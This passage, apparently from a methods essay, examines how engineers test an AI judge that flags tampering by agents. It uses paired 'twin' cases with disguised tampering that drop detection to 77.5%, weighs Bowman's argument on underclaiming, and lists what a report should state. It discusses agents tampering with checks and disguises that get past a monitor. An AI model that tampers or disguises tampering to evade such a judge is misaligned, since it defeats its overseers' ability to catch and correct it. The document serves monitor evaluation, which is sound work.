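The result would not cover disguises the engineers didn't try, or clues they overlooked and left in both versions. It also wouldn't show how the judge handles much longer runs, or whether real agents tamper in these ways. This judge would already score at the ceiling on the new corpus, so the engineers would need harder cases to tell whether another judge was better. They should still keep the twins, because a later version of the judge might start to miss them.

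Moshood and colleagues identified 11 claims in the developers' published safety reports that a refusal could test. Confirmed failures contradicted six of them. For another three, they reported that they had observed no counterexample, which they distinguish from verifying the claim. They marked the last two as not covered because the benchmark had no suitable request for them. The company could use the same three labels for each form of tampering.

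### Whether hard tests understate systems

A critic could object that the engineers set out to make the judge fail and succeeded. Almost any system has weaknesses, so someone who looks hard enough can always produce a low score. Bowman (2021) made this argument about earlier language models in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. One of his examples was tests made up only of cases that a particular model had got wrong. That model is bound to score zero on them, and he called absolute scores on such tests "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

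Bowman also showed that papers can keep citing a failure after newer systems have reduced it. In 2017, researchers found that adding distracting sentences to a text could make programs answer questions about it incorrectly. The best program's score fell from 81 to 39 on one of their altered tests. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the same test, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as if it applied to current systems.

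He thought this was harmful as well as inaccurate. If the people who run a system can see that it works, they have little reason to trust researchers who say it doesn't, and may then ignore valid warnings about it. The company's engineers could lose their managers' trust in the same way if they announced that the judge misses almost a quarter of all tampering.

The objection holds for that announcement but not for the inference about the corpus, which compares the judge's verdicts on two versions of the same case and doesn't treat 77.5% as a measure of general ability. The engineers froze the twins before running the judge on them, so they could not have kept only the ones it missed. If the twins are valid, even a small but reliable drop shows that the plain cases could not reveal some of the judge's failures.

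The size of the drop is harder to defend. The engineers chose the disguises knowing what usually gives tampering away, and subtler ones would probably have produced a lower rate. So they can't use the 22.5-point difference to measure how bad the old corpus was, or compare it with the drop another team found using its own disguises.

Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. The company can follow this rule by testing a current judge and explaining how it made the twins.

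### What a report should state

A reader can check the inference if the report gives:

- the judge's name, version, instructions and cut-off, whether they were the same for both sets, and whether stronger judges were available
- the number of cases flagged in each group, including the harmless ones, and how many pairs changed in each direction
- who confirmed that the tampering survived, what they could see, and how often they disagreed
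- who or what wrote and filtered the cases, and whether anyone had run the judge on them before freezing the set
- the results on cases from a held-out model
- the detection rate for each kind of disguise, and the reason for any mix behind an overall rate
- how many cases the engineers excluded or relabelled, and why
- what evidence there is that real agents tamper in these ways
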